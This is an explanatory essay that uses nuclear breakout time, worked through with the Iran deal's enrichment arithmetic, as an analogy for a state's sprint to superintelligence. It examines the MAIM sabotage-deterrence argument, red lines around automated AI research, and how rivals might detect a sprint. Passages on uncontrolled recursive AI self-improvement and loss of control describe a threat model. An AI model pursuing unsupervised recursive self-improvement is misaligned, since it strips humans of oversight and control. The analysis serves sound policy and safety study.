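# Nuclear breakout time as an analogy for a sprint to superintelligence

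## How nuclear breakout time is measured, and why the Iran deal set it at one year

Nuclear breakout time is how long a country would need to make enough weapon-grade material for one nuclear bomb after deciding to do so. Some AI policy writers use the idea to ask how much warning rivals would have if a state made an all-out attempt to reach superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks).

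The measure became widely known through the negotiations over Iran's nuclear programme. In July 2015 Iran and six powers (China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work in exchange for relief from sanctions. American officials defended those limits largely by citing their effect on breakout time. *Parameters for a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, the White House's summary of the framework reached in Lausanne that spring, put Iran's breakout time at two to three months and said the deal would extend it to at least a year, for at least ten years.

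### Latency, breakout and sneak-out

A plant that enriches uranium for power reactors can also enrich it for bombs, so a country may acquire much of what it needs for a weapon without deciding to build one. Political scientists use the term nuclear latency for the capacity of a country without nuclear weapons to build them, often expressed as the time it would need. *Almost Nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) studies latency using a dataset of the known plants for enriching uranium or separating plutonium worldwide between 1939 and 2012. Its 253 entries include laboratory-scale facilities, such as one in Algeria.

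Some governments deliberately stay close to having a bomb without building one. This is called hedging, and it is hard to identify from outside because a country that only wants reactor fuel uses the same centrifuges. Breakout time doesn't resolve this, since it measures capacity rather than intent. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) illustrates the point with Iran's own record. Between May 2019 and June 2020, Iran's estimated breakout time fell from about a year to three to six months, yet Iranian officials told inspectors of each step in advance and US officials saw no decision to build a weapon.

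Public discussion tends to conflate three measures. Breakout time, in the strict sense, is how long a country would need to produce enough weapon-grade uranium or plutonium for one bomb. The second measure also includes the time needed to make a working device, which means turning uranium gas into metal, machining a core, and building the explosives and detonators around it. The third, sneak-out time, applies when a country does the work at secret sites instead of the ones it has declared to inspectors.

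According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), US intelligence judged at the end of the JCPOA talks that Iran would need about a year for the weapon-building steps, and assumed that it could carry them out while still enriching uranium. Before the deal, then, Iran was two to three months from having enough enriched uranium for a bomb, but about a year from having a bomb. Under the deal, it was about a year from both. If those estimates were right, the JCPOA hardly changed how long Iran would need to build a weapon. It lengthened the enrichment stage, which takes place in large plants that inspectors monitor, whereas the later steps, as the Arms Control Association notes, are easier to hide and harder to quantify.

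### How much work a bomb's worth of uranium takes

Natural uranium contains 0.711% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Power-reactor fuel usually has less than 5%, and weapons use about 90%. A gas centrifuge raises the share by spinning uranium hexafluoride (UF6), a gas that is about 67.6% uranium by weight. This separates the gas into a product stream richer in uranium-235 and a waste stream poorer in it. Engineers link centrifuges into cascades because a single machine does very little enrichment.

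To compare such plants, engineers need a measure of effort that does not depend on the material they happen to be enriching. The physicist Paul Dirac supplied the basis for one in 1941. Barzashka and Oelrich, in *Separation Theory*, explain it as the increase in "value" that a machine adds to the uranium passing through it, where the value of a kilogram with a fraction x of uranium-235 is

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x)).

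The function is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and climbs steeply towards purity in either direction. The effort of enrichment is the value of what comes out minus the value of what went in:

separative work = P·V(x_p) + W·V(x_w) − F·V(x_f).

P, W and F are the kilograms of product, waste and feed, and the x terms are their enrichment levels. The result is in separative work units (SWU), the standard measure of the effort needed to enrich uranium. Enrichment conserves both total uranium and uranium-235, so F = P + W and F·x_f = P·x_p + W·x_w. The three enrichment levels and the amount of product therefore determine the amounts of feed and waste.

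The amount of product comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes. Its safeguards glossary defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". The IAEA sets this at 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, which is 27.8 kg of uranium at 90% enrichment. The figure includes an allowance for manufacturing losses, and countries with experience have made bombs with less. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, warns against the common habit of treating the figure as the minimum for a bomb.

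If the plant starts with natural uranium and its waste still contains 0.3% uranium-235, the mass balance requires 6,062 kg of feed, of which 6,035 kg becomes waste. The values per kilogram are 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the waste and 4.869 for the feed, so the separative work is 49 + 34,828 − 29,517, or about 5,360 SWU. Barzashka and Oelrich get the same number. The result is very different for uranium that is already partly enriched.

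| Starting material | Uranium-235 left in waste | Uranium fed in | Separative work for 27.8 kg at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium (0.711%) | 0.3% | 6,062 kg | about 5,360 SWU |
| Reactor-grade (3.67%) | 0.7% | 835 kg | about 1,465 SWU |
| Highly enriched (60%) | 20% | 49 kg | about 62 SWU |

Most of the enrichment work comes in the early stages, when the plant has to remove huge quantities of uranium-238. By the time a country holds enough uranium at 3.67%, it has done nearly three-quarters of the work, and at 60% it has done almost all of it. Breakout time therefore depends as much on the stockpile as on the centrifuges. The physicists Frank von Hippel and Alex Glaser have called low-enriched uranium "stored enrichment work".

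A plant's operator can choose waste levels other than those in the table. Discarding richer waste takes less work per kilogram of product but uses more feed, so a government in a hurry would do it if it had plenty of feed.

### The deal's limits and the twelve months

The JCPOA limited both Iran's centrifuges and its enriched uranium stockpile. Its text, reproduced in full in UN Security Council *Resolution 2231* (2015), restricted Iran to 5,060 first-generation IR-1 centrifuges in no more than 30 cascades at the Natanz plant for ten years. For fifteen years, Iran could not enrich beyond 3.67% or keep more than 300 kg of UF6 at that level, and had to sell any excess abroad or dilute it. Natanz was to be the only enrichment site, and Iran agreed to keep enrichment and nuclear material out of Fordow, a plant under a mountain, for fifteen years. The deal is effectively no longer in force, but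 its limits are still the standard example of how to restrict breakout.

If each IR-1 does 0.9 SWU of work a year, the permitted plant delivers 5,060 × 0.9 = 4,554 SWU a year. The 300 kg of UF6 contains about 203 kg of uranium. Enriching it to 90% U-235, leaving 0.7% U-235 in the waste, takes about 356 SWU and yields 6.7 kg of weapon-grade uranium, only a quarter of what a bomb needs. The other 21 kg has to come from natural uranium, which takes about 4,058 SWU. The total is 4,414 SWU, or 11.6 months of work for the plant.

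The same machines would need less than four months with an unlimited stock of uranium enriched to 3.67%, and about five days with enough uranium enriched to 60%. The stockpile limit had to be so low because the centrifuge limit alone would not have produced a one-year breakout time.

The calculation ignores breakdowns, spillage and the time Iran would need to rearrange its cascades, all of which would lengthen the breakout time. If Iran had natural uranium to spare and left 0.4% uranium-235 in the waste instead of 0.3%, the time would drop to about ten and a half months.

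A larger uncertainty is the 0.9 SWU figure, an assumption about how well the machines performed in Iranian hands. Glaser (2008), in *Characteristics of the Gas Centrifuge for Uranium Enrichment*, estimated 2 to 3 SWU a year for the design the IR-1 is derived from. At 2.5 SWU, the permitted plant would need only about four months. Analysts once disagreed widely about the figure. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015) cites two estimates from late 2009 of how long 3,000 IR-1s would take to make a bomb's worth from natural uranium. One was about a year and the other was four years, which by the formula above implies roughly 1.8 and 0.45 SWU per machine.

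Later evidence narrowed the gap. The Arms Control Association considers the IR-1's output fairly well established by more than a decade of IAEA reports, and cites a press report that the United States ran its own cascade of IR-1s to check its assumptions. The White House's pre-deal estimate of two to three months also roughly fits an output of 0.9 SWU per machine. FPRI counted about 10,180 IR-1s in operation in 2014, and Iran had far more low-enriched uranium than one bomb required. At 0.9 SWU each, those machines would have needed a little under two months to enrich enough for one bomb. That is about what one would expect, since the calculation leaves out the time needed to rearrange cascades.

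### Why negotiators settled on a year

The one-year figure came from an estimate of how long other governments would need to react, not from the physics of enrichment. In *Inflection Point*, Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, defined a "breakout capability" as the point at which Iran could make fissile material so quickly or so secretly that other countries could not detect it and respond in time. By this definition, whether a breakout time is long or short depends on how quickly other countries can detect the effort and respond.

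The target for breakout time changed during the talks. Common Dreams' *US Political Breakout Demand Could Derail Iran Nuclear Talks* (2014) quotes Robert Einhorn, who was the State Department's adviser on nonproliferation until 2013, as wanting "a minimum of 6 to 12 months at all times". Chin and Lincy (2015), in *What Does a One Year "Breakout" Really Mean?*, trace the one-year figure to a January 2014 interview with Gary Samore, who had recently left the White House and thought the administration would settle for a year. By October 2014, Secretary of State John Kerry was describing the goal as at least a year. In February 2015, the British foreign secretary, Philip Hammond, called it the negotiators' "key red line".

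One year was meant to be long enough for inspectors to notice a violation and for governments to confirm it, consult one another, and impose new sanctions. If sanctions failed, there would still be time for military action before Iran had enough uranium for a bomb.

Critics questioned several steps in this sequence. Michael Hayden (a former CIA director), Olli Heinonen (a former head of safeguards at the IAEA) and Ray Takeyh (a former State Department official) argued in an op-ed reprinted as Derasat's *The Iran Time Bomb* that officials would first have to validate the evidence through a bureaucratic process, and that a year might not be enough both to detect a violation and to reverse it. Chin and Lincy doubted that new sanctions could take effect within a year, in which case the standard relied on a threat of force, whether or not its supporters said so. In the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing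 113-677*, a senator similarly predicted that when the warning came, the only option left would probably be military.

The Foreign Policy Research Institute argued that if the response were an air strike, it would take weeks, and the rest of the one-year breakout time would add little.

These objections conflict, and together they show how much the right length depends on the response a government has in mind. A year is more time than a government needs to bomb a plant (Samore called it "more than enough"), but probably barely enough for economic pressure to work. The figure's appeal was also partly political, as Samore said the administration needed it to sell the deal to Congress and to allies. A State Department official described breakout more modestly to the Congressional Research Service, as a useful metric for quantifying American goals and organising the technical negotiations.

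### How inspections made the year usable

Breakout time starts with the decision to break out, but other governments can act only after they detect the attempt. The time then remaining is the warning time. If a twelve-month breakout goes undetected for ten months, the warning time is two months, which is less than Iran's rivals would have had before the deal if they had detected a breakout immediately.

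Much of the JCPOA's text deals with closing that gap. Iran agreed to give IAEA inspectors daily access to the relevant buildings at Natanz on request. It also accepted instruments that continuously measure enrichment levels, electronic seals that transmit their status, and an increase in the number of designated inspectors to between 130 and 150. Cameras and seals would cover the stored centrifuges. Under these conditions, inspectors would probably have discovered enrichment past 3.67% within days, and expelling them would itself have raised the alarm.

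Small changes in breakout time also matter more when inspections are frequent. In testimony on the interim agreement that preceded the JCPOA, Albright, who headed the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington, estimated that diluting or converting Iran's uranium enriched to nearly 20% would lengthen breakout from 1–1.6 months to 1.9–2.2 months. He conceded that this might look minor, but judged it significant given daily inspections at the enrichment plants.

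FPRI worried about a slower kind of cheating. Iran could blame a technical fault or a shipping delay for its failure to get rid of surplus uranium, and build up its stockpile while appearing to comply. Under the same assumptions as before, the permitted plant would produce about 120 kg of UF6 at 3.67% each month, so three months of delay would raise the stockpile from 300 to about 660 kg and cut the breakout time from 11.6 to 8.6 months. Each month of stalling shortens the breakout time by a month, because the centrifuges are doing enrichment that the bomb would need anyway. The key question is how governments would treat the first breach of the 300 kg limit. Inspectors can measure it easily, but it is hard to imagine any government starting a war over it.

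### Objections to the measure

The deal let Iran keep its surplus centrifuges. Iran had installed about 19,000 machines before the agreement, including roughly a thousand of the more powerful IR-2m, and it moved the surplus into storage at Natanz. Before the final text was written, FPRI argued that Iran could put surplus machines back to work during a breakout. North Korea had reversed similar disabling measures faster than expected, and Albright's institute could not identify a method of disabling centrifuges that would take more than six months to reverse.

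This is a serious point, because if Iran brought all of its roughly 18,500 IR-1s back into service six months into a breakout, the total time would shrink from 11.6 months to about seven and a half. But the deal required Iran to remove much of the pipework and electrical equipment along with the centrifuges, and to leave it all under continuous monitoring. Iran would have had to break seals in front of cameras and rebuild its cascades while other governments were deciding what to do. The breakout would still take less than a year, but the lost months would come after those governments had been warned.

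A second complaint is that breakout time covers only producing enough uranium for a bomb, not building the bomb. The IAEA estimates that turning highly enriched uranium compounds into finished metal parts takes one to three weeks, but only for a country that has already built and tested everything else it needs. Iran had not, so the American estimate for building a weapon was a year. FPRI, which opposed the emerging deal, and the Arms Control Association, which supported the JCPOA, agree that one bomb would also be of little use, since a test would consume it and an untested design deters poorly. Enriching enough uranium for two bombs would have taken more than two years at the plant the deal permitted.

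This view is right that breakout time overstates how quickly Iran could have fielded a weapon, and so overstates the danger. Negotiators still had a practical reason to use it, because a country can move a few dozen kilograms of weapon-grade uranium from a known plant to an undiscovered workshop.

The one-year margin was also temporary. Stephen Rademaker, a former State Department official, asked in *Testimony by Stephen Rademaker to the House Foreign Relations Committee* why a margin that was so important in 2015 would matter less after ten or fifteen years. The White House could point to inspection measures that lasted longer, some for 25 years, but these preserve the chance of detection without keeping breakout time at twelve months.

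Secret sites are the most serious difficulty, because the one-year estimate assumed that Iran would use its declared plants. The Congressional Research Service reasoned in *Iran's Nuclear Program* that inspectors would almost certainly catch any attempt at a known site, so a government set on a bomb would probably build somewhere else. More advanced centrifuges would make that easier. FPRI cites estimates that the IR-8 has seven to sixteen times the capacity of an IR-1. If so, about 320 to 720 of them could match the whole permitted plant at Natanz.

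To guard against a secret plant, the JCPOA let inspectors monitor the supplies one would need. The IAEA could monitor all uranium ore concentrate for 25 years. For 20 years it could count and track the rotor tubes and bellows that go into centrifuges, and Iran had to declare the machines that make them. To cheat, Iran would have needed a hidden source of uranium and a hidden centrifuge workshop as well as a hidden plant. If inspectors suspected an undeclared site, Iran and the IAEA had 14 days to agree on access. If they failed, a joint commission of the parties had another 7 days to decide what Iran must do, and Iran had 3 more to comply.

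Those 24 days are short compared with a year, but they begin only when inspectors ask to see a particular place. How long a secret plant might run before then depends on intelligence and luck, and the twelve-month figure does not account for that time. Both before and after the deal took effect, IAEA and US officials said they were confident they could detect a breakout at declared or secret facilities.

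## The argument that rivals could stop a sprint before it succeeds

The one-year standard for Iran was based on the assumption that other governments could stop a breakout if they learned of it early enough. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes a similar assumption about AI. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state sprinting for superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, and that this expectation can keep states from sprinting at all. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction.

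### Motive and means

The argument starts with the threat a successful sprint would pose to everyone else. The authors expect superintelligence to speed up all military research, so they worry less about any single weapon than about a growing lead. Their examples include technology that locates hidden submarines and a missile defence that could stop a retaliatory strike. Either could undermine a rival's nuclear deterrent and leave the winner with what they call a "strategic monopoly".

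A failed sprint would threaten rivals too. The authors think the likely route to superintelligence is an intelligence recursion, in which many AIs design the next generation without human involvement. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that works at 100 times human pace. Even if these copies made progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take a year. The authors consider loss of control "highly likely and the default" if people ran this process as fast as possible. A rival government therefore has a reason to intervene whether it expects the sprint to go well or badly.

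A rival would also have the means to stop a sprint. Frontier AI projects need very large datacentres, which satellites can see and nobody can currently defend against hypersonic missiles. The authors also think that securing AI companies against the most capable foreign intelligence services would take years of extreme effort. Their escalation ladder of possible responses runs from espionage through covert sabotage, overt cyberattack and physical attack to wider hostilities, though they think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary.

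They conclude from this that states seeking an AI monopoly "must assume competitors will maim their project before it nears completion". A government that believes this has little reason to start. They think no treaty is necessary, because states only have to recognise the position they are in. They hope the standoff will eventually give way to a slow recursion under international supervision, with negotiated sharing of the benefits.

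Oscar Delaney's IAPS paper *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* distinguishes the argument's prediction from its recommendation. The prediction is that threats or acts of sabotage will prevent any one state from building superintelligence alone. The recommendation is that states should make the resulting standoff more stable. There would be much less reason to follow the recommendation if rivals could not stop a sprint.

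The precedents that Hendrycks and colleagues cite support their argument less than they might seem to. Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. In both cases the United States held back and its rival built an arsenal. Hendrycks and colleagues could answer that America was able to live with a nuclear-armed China, whereas nobody could live with a rival's superintelligence. But governments would have to believe that while the sprint was still under way in order to act in time.

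### The interval the argument needs

Explaining MAIM in terms of breakout time adds something to it. Hendrycks and colleagues never use the terms "breakout time" or "latency" in the expert version of their paper. An appendix lists ways to measure progress on each part of their strategy, but none measures how long a sprint takes. The only measure for deterrence is the number of critical unknown software flaws that could disable a major AI project. The Time op-ed announcing the paper, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, doesn't use either term, although it describes a state "on the cusp" of superintelligence as an emergency for its rivals.

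It is a reasonable addition, because "before it nears completion" is a deadline. Rivals have to discover the sprint, agree on what they have found, choose a response and make it work, all before the sprinting state has an AI strong enough to protect it. The argument holds only if

detection time + decision time + response time < length of the sprint.

If a sprint takes six months and rivals notice it after four, they have two months of warning. If they spend one month deciding what to do, their sabotage has to take effect within the other. Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organisation RAND, that a state can prevent its rivals' strike if it reaches superintelligence before they strike.

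The escalation ladder uses up some of this time, because a government that starts with mild measures has to see whether they work before it tries harsher ones. Covert sabotage may also fail as a warning. Training runs can disappoint for ordinary technical reasons, so the target may blame the damage on bad luck and never learn that a rival is prepared to act.

Sabotage can also lengthen a sprint. If an attack sets a project back by three months, rivals have three more months to negotiate or attack again. They therefore don't have to destroy the project in a single attack if they can keep interrupting it.

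The paper estimates that a state sheltering its project from attack by burying a datacentre deep underground could take three to five times as long as it would to build an ordinary one. If an ordinary datacentre took two years, a buried one would take six to ten. Burying it could also raise total spending to several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could sabotage the site during construction, and the owner would find it very hard to expand the finished facility tenfold.

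Those extra years are the time needed to build a shelter, and they would give rivals plenty of warning. But a state could skip the excavation, sprint in the datacentres it already had and accept a shorter period of exposure to attack. The estimate therefore doesn't show whether rivals could act in time against a state that didn't build a shelter.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) have since written, in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, that in most projections a recursion takes "months to years" to produce superintelligence. They regard that as ample time to disrupt the recursion. Other writers expect it to take days or weeks.

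### Why Iran is a closer parallel than mutual assured destruction

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to fortify their datacentres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty so that each remained vulnerable to the other. Their model for mutual observation is the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed surveillance flights. They also suggest inspections, perhaps by AI systems that would report whether a datacentre complied with the rules but would not reveal its owner's secrets.

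*Superintelligence Strategy* also proposes to treat advanced AI chips "like we treat enriched uranium", with licences, records of every transfer, tamper-evident cameras and verified disposal. These measures resemble those in the Iran deal, but that deal's limits were meant to lengthen Iran's breakout time, while the chip controls are meant to keep chips away from terrorists and small rogue states. The controls don't limit how many chips a superpower may own, and the paper calls for the West to manufacture more of its own. Better records might help rivals notice a sprint, but they wouldn't slow it down.

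The comparison with Iran is clearest in the later defence of MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja call the parallel with MAD "pedagogical" and say that MAIM relies on preemption rather than on retaliation, as MAD does. They compare this preemption to "the ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts". They wrote this three months after American aircraft bombed Iranian enrichment plants.

Under MAD, each side already has the weapon, and the threat of retaliation is meant to stop the other from using it. That threat works even if the retaliation would come late, as long as a country's forces can survive a first strike. Policy towards Iran was meant to stop it from getting the weapon, so a response that arrived after Iran had the bomb would have failed. MAIM is also meant to stop a rival before it succeeds, so breakout time is a better guide to it than the size of anyone's arsenal.

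The parallel with Iran is limited because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with after an American strike, whereas China and the United States both have them. A government that attacked either country's AI project would face the same kind of deadline as Iran's opponents and would also risk nuclear escalation, as the Cold War powers did.

Iran also offers mixed evidence that sabotage works. Hendrycks and colleagues compare covert sabotage of AI to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's enrichment programme. Years later, the United States still thought it necessary to bomb the enrichment plants. Sabotage had delayed the programme without ending it, and the value of a delay depends on what governments do with the extra time.

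### Do the conditions for deterrence hold?

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that make nuclear deterrence effective and find that MAIM clearly meets none of them. They think four are missing: a clear red line, visible attacks, certainty about who is responsible, and a shared understanding of the rules. They are unsure about the other three, which are whether a country could still retaliate after being attacked, whether its response would succeed, and whether states could keep control of the technology.

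Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these are tests for retaliation, and that MAIM doesn't depend on it. Some of the conditions then no longer apply, because a saboteur can stop a project without anyone knowing who did it and doesn't need forces that could survive a first strike. The remaining conditions become more important, because a country that is slow to notice a sprint may lose its only chance to act, whereas it could still retaliate after taking time to identify a nuclear attacker. Preemption depends on rivals' ability to see one another's progress, which is the subject of AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025).

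The threat also has to be believable. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might then prefer the risk of American superintelligence to the risk of nuclear war. The United States could encourage that choice by threatening massive retaliation for any sabotage. A commenter defending MAIM below the article accepted that a state could protect its project this way, and called the option plausible though destabilising.

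Wildeford and Delaney add that most governments regard training an AI as normal and bombing a datacentre as unacceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that attitude to change as officials grasp what superintelligence would mean. There is some sign of this change. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a former national security official's proposal that the United States start preparing for strikes on Chinese datacentres. That proposal is still far from a threat that Beijing would have to take seriously.

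Wildeford and Delaney also doubt the premise that the leader would pull far ahead. When they wrote, they put China about six months behind the United States. Schmidt gave a similar estimate in May 2026, saying the gap was under six months, though a year earlier he had believed it was one to two years, according to IT之家's *谷歌前CEO施密特批中国AI开源* (2026).

A small gap between two countries makes MAIM less necessary if it stays small. But a recursion could turn a few months' lead into a large difference in capability, as the same commenter argued. The gap also measures how far behind the rival starts, not how much warning it gets. A rival six months behind might have much more or much less than six months to react.

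Theft could narrow the gap more quickly. China might steal the model weights, the files that contain a trained AI, and keep up without destroying anything. Iran's opponents had no equivalent option, since copying a centrifuge design doesn't slow the country that already has it. Stealing weights doesn't slow the leader either, but it could remove the advantage that made the sprint worthwhile.

### Would the threat cost a state enough to deter it?

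*Refining MAIM*, an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defines deterrence as making an action less attractive by attaching harmful consequences to it. In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubt that MAIM does this. A state loses its programme whether it stops voluntarily or is sabotaged. If the outcome is the same either way, the state might as well try.

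Some simple arithmetic shows how strong the objection is. Count stopping voluntarily as zero. A state that sprints gains V if it succeeds, and if rivals stop it, it loses c, which is whatever the sabotage costs beyond the programme itself. If p is the probability that rivals stop the sprint, the threat deters only when

p·c > (1 − p)·V.

If Rehman and colleagues are right that the extra cost, c, is close to zero, sprinting is worthwhile unless rivals are almost certain to stop the sprint. If the chance of being stopped, p, is 90%, c must exceed one-ninth of the prize to deter a sprint. If p is 50%, c must exceed the whole prize. A shorter sprint gives rivals less time, which lowers p, so they must threaten something worse to deter it.

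A state would probably lose less by complying than by sprinting, though. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to give up only destabilising projects, and to leave ordinary AI services alone. A state that complied would keep its datacentres and its commercial AI industry, while a state that sprinted might lose both. The danger of losing control of AI also reduces V. If that danger is as large as Hendrycks and colleagues believe, a well-informed government wouldn't sprint even without a threat from rivals. The threat therefore matters most for governments that think the danger is smaller.

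Hendrycks and Khoja argue instead that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to sprint. Such a state would have to divert money from research to defences, and might choose less risky methods if rivals tied their threats to a recursion. If it refused inspections and fortified its datacentres anyway, other governments would have good evidence of its intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja also doubt that any state would press on despite such a response.

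Most of this reply supports the claim that rivals could slow and expose a sprint, which is weaker than the claim that they could deter one. That may still be enough, since Hendrycks and Khoja hope only to delay superintelligence for some years while states build a system they can verify. But the argument then depends more on time, because a delay helps only if rivals use it.

Mazarr has since objected that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. This is persuasive if the aim is to disable a country's whole AI industry, but stopping one project in a few huge datacentres would be easier, at least until its owner moved the work elsewhere. Mazarr also fears that mutual threats of preemption would leave both sides nearly paranoid and ready to strike on ambiguous evidence. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that any race to superintelligence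 would create this danger, and that clear escalation ladders and inspections would reduce it.

Mazarr instead proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, while making their own AI infrastructure and the rest of society harder to damage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience. This approach is nearly the reverse of the MAIM proposal, under which datacentres would stay vulnerable. Mazarr can recommend it because he expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, none of which would give one country complete dominance. If he is wrong about that, hardened and dispersed datacentres would make a sprint much more difficult to stop.

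## How long a sprint would take, and whether rivals would notice

Sceptics of MAIM doubt that rivals could detect a sprint and stop it in time. A recursion might be over within weeks, and even a slower one might look like ordinary AI research from outside.

### Where to draw the red line

A red line is an activity or threshold that a state says would make it act. Hendrycks and Khoja give the recursion as an example, and think a rival state's recursion would clearly warrant sabotage.

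In MIRI's April 2025 analysis, David Abecassis objects that this is the latest a state could react. He calls the problem "breakout". He thinks an acceptable use of AI, such as writing software autonomously, is very close to a decisive advantage, such as a cyberweapon that can disable a nuclear arsenal. Rivals would need closer monitoring and faster reactions than he thinks they could achieve in practice. Hendrycks and Khoja take him to be describing a recursion that lasts days to weeks.

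Even if recursion were slower, it would still be hard to say when it had started. Abecassis expects AI's help to AI researchers to grow smoothly, which would allow "salami slicing", where a state advances in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. Drawing the line a little earlier, at models capable of automating research, doesn't help much, because a company that trains a model to program better will probably get a better AI researcher as well. A foreign government would have to judge a new model's abilities from a distance, when even the company's own engineers can't fully predict them and can extend them after the main training run.

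Abecassis also thinks the plan for inspections is circular. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to accept inspectors, but a state would have to tie that threat to a red line it can't monitor until the inspectors arrive.

Hendrycks and Khoja, who expect a recursion to last months to years, reply that a red line can deter without being precise. The United States has no precise threshold for a nuclear response to a cyberattack, yet no rival has taken down its power grid to test the limit. Courts also enforce laws that use words like "reasonable". States could begin with a loose red line and clarify it in talks. If the talks failed, the first mild acts of sabotage would show that a state had gone too far. Hendrycks and Khoja accept, however, that some thresholds, such as "AGI", mean too little to deter anyone.

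The power grid is an imperfect comparison, because everyone notices a blackout. Adversaries may be unsure how much damage to the grid would provoke a nuclear response, but they know the victim will notice the damage. In a recursion, rivals might not know anything had happened. Ambiguity may still keep a cautious government well short of the threshold for a response, but it does less to help its rivals decide when to act.

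As a fallback, Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that if a recursion turns out to be too close to superintelligence, inspections could help states commit to earlier red lines with wider safety margins. This brings them closer to Abecassis, who would draw the line at advanced chip production or at the concentration of computing power in datacentres, accepting that this would delay some of AI's benefits.

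### Why the AI clock is harder to calculate

Analysts could estimate Iran's breakout time because they knew how much uranium a bomb needed, how much work it took to enrich it, and roughly how much of that work each centrifuge did. AI has no agreed finishing quantity like the 25 kg used for uranium. Oscar Delaney points out in a review for IAPS that superintelligence has no discrete threshold that would automatically make a country supreme if it got there a week before its rival. A country's advantage would depend on how far its capabilities were ahead of its rival's.

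AI also has no unit like the SWU. The closest candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed it as a common measure for AI developers in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) and published OpenAI's own record. Under his proposal, companies would adopt common limits based partly on loss, and each would commit not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

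Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded with the equivalent curve for Anthropic, where he is chief science officer. He values loss as a research tool but notes that it misses gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Those gains can be large. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Lorica adds that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning instead.

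Loss is also difficult to compare between companies, unlike separative work units, which mean the same thing at every enrichment plant. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) explains that the scores depend on the test data and on how each model divides text into pieces.

Finally, AI research may speed itself up. A centrifuge runs no faster because of the uranium it has already enriched, but a better AI may be a better AI researcher. The following illustration uses invented numbers and is not a forecast. Suppose that superintelligence requires ten years of work at today's pace, and that the pace rises smoothly until it is ten times as fast at the finish. If x is the share of the work already done and t is time in years, then

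dx/dt = 0.1 · 10^x,

and the time left is (10 / ln 10) · (10^(−x) − 0.1) years. The table compares this with a constant pace, and with a pace that rises to a hundred times today's.

| Work already done | Time left at constant pace | Time left if pace rises tenfold | Time left if pace rises a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 years | 3.9 years | 2.1 years |
| 50% | 5 years | 11 months | 10 weeks |
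| 80% | 2 years | 3 months | 12 days |

Under the tenfold assumption, the first half of the work takes three-quarters of the time. Rivals who need six months to detect the project, decide and act would have to start when it was no more than two-thirds complete. At a constant pace, they could start when it was 95% complete. The last column shows how people who agree about the amount of work can still disagree about whether the end would take months or days.

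The final stages of a uranium breakout also take less time, but only because they require less work. The centrifuges run at the same speed throughout, so an inspector who has measured the stockpile and counted the machines can calculate the time left. A government watching an AI project would also have to predict how much the work will speed up, which the project's own researchers may not know.

The curve is simpler than real research would be. Experiments take computing power and time, and new ideas may become harder to find, so the feedback could fade instead of sustaining itself. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham examined this possibility in July 2026 for METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems.

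### Evidence on the pace of AI research

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's loss record, which covers 13 models, and found a break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, seven times as fast. An improvement of 0.1 would take four and a half years at the earlier rate and less than eight months at the later one.

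AI may not be the cause. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, proposes instead that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research at once, with computing power to spare. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape might be a measurement artefact. The blog *Don't Worry About the Vase* expresses doubt about this, but notes that OpenAI admits its test dataset is small.

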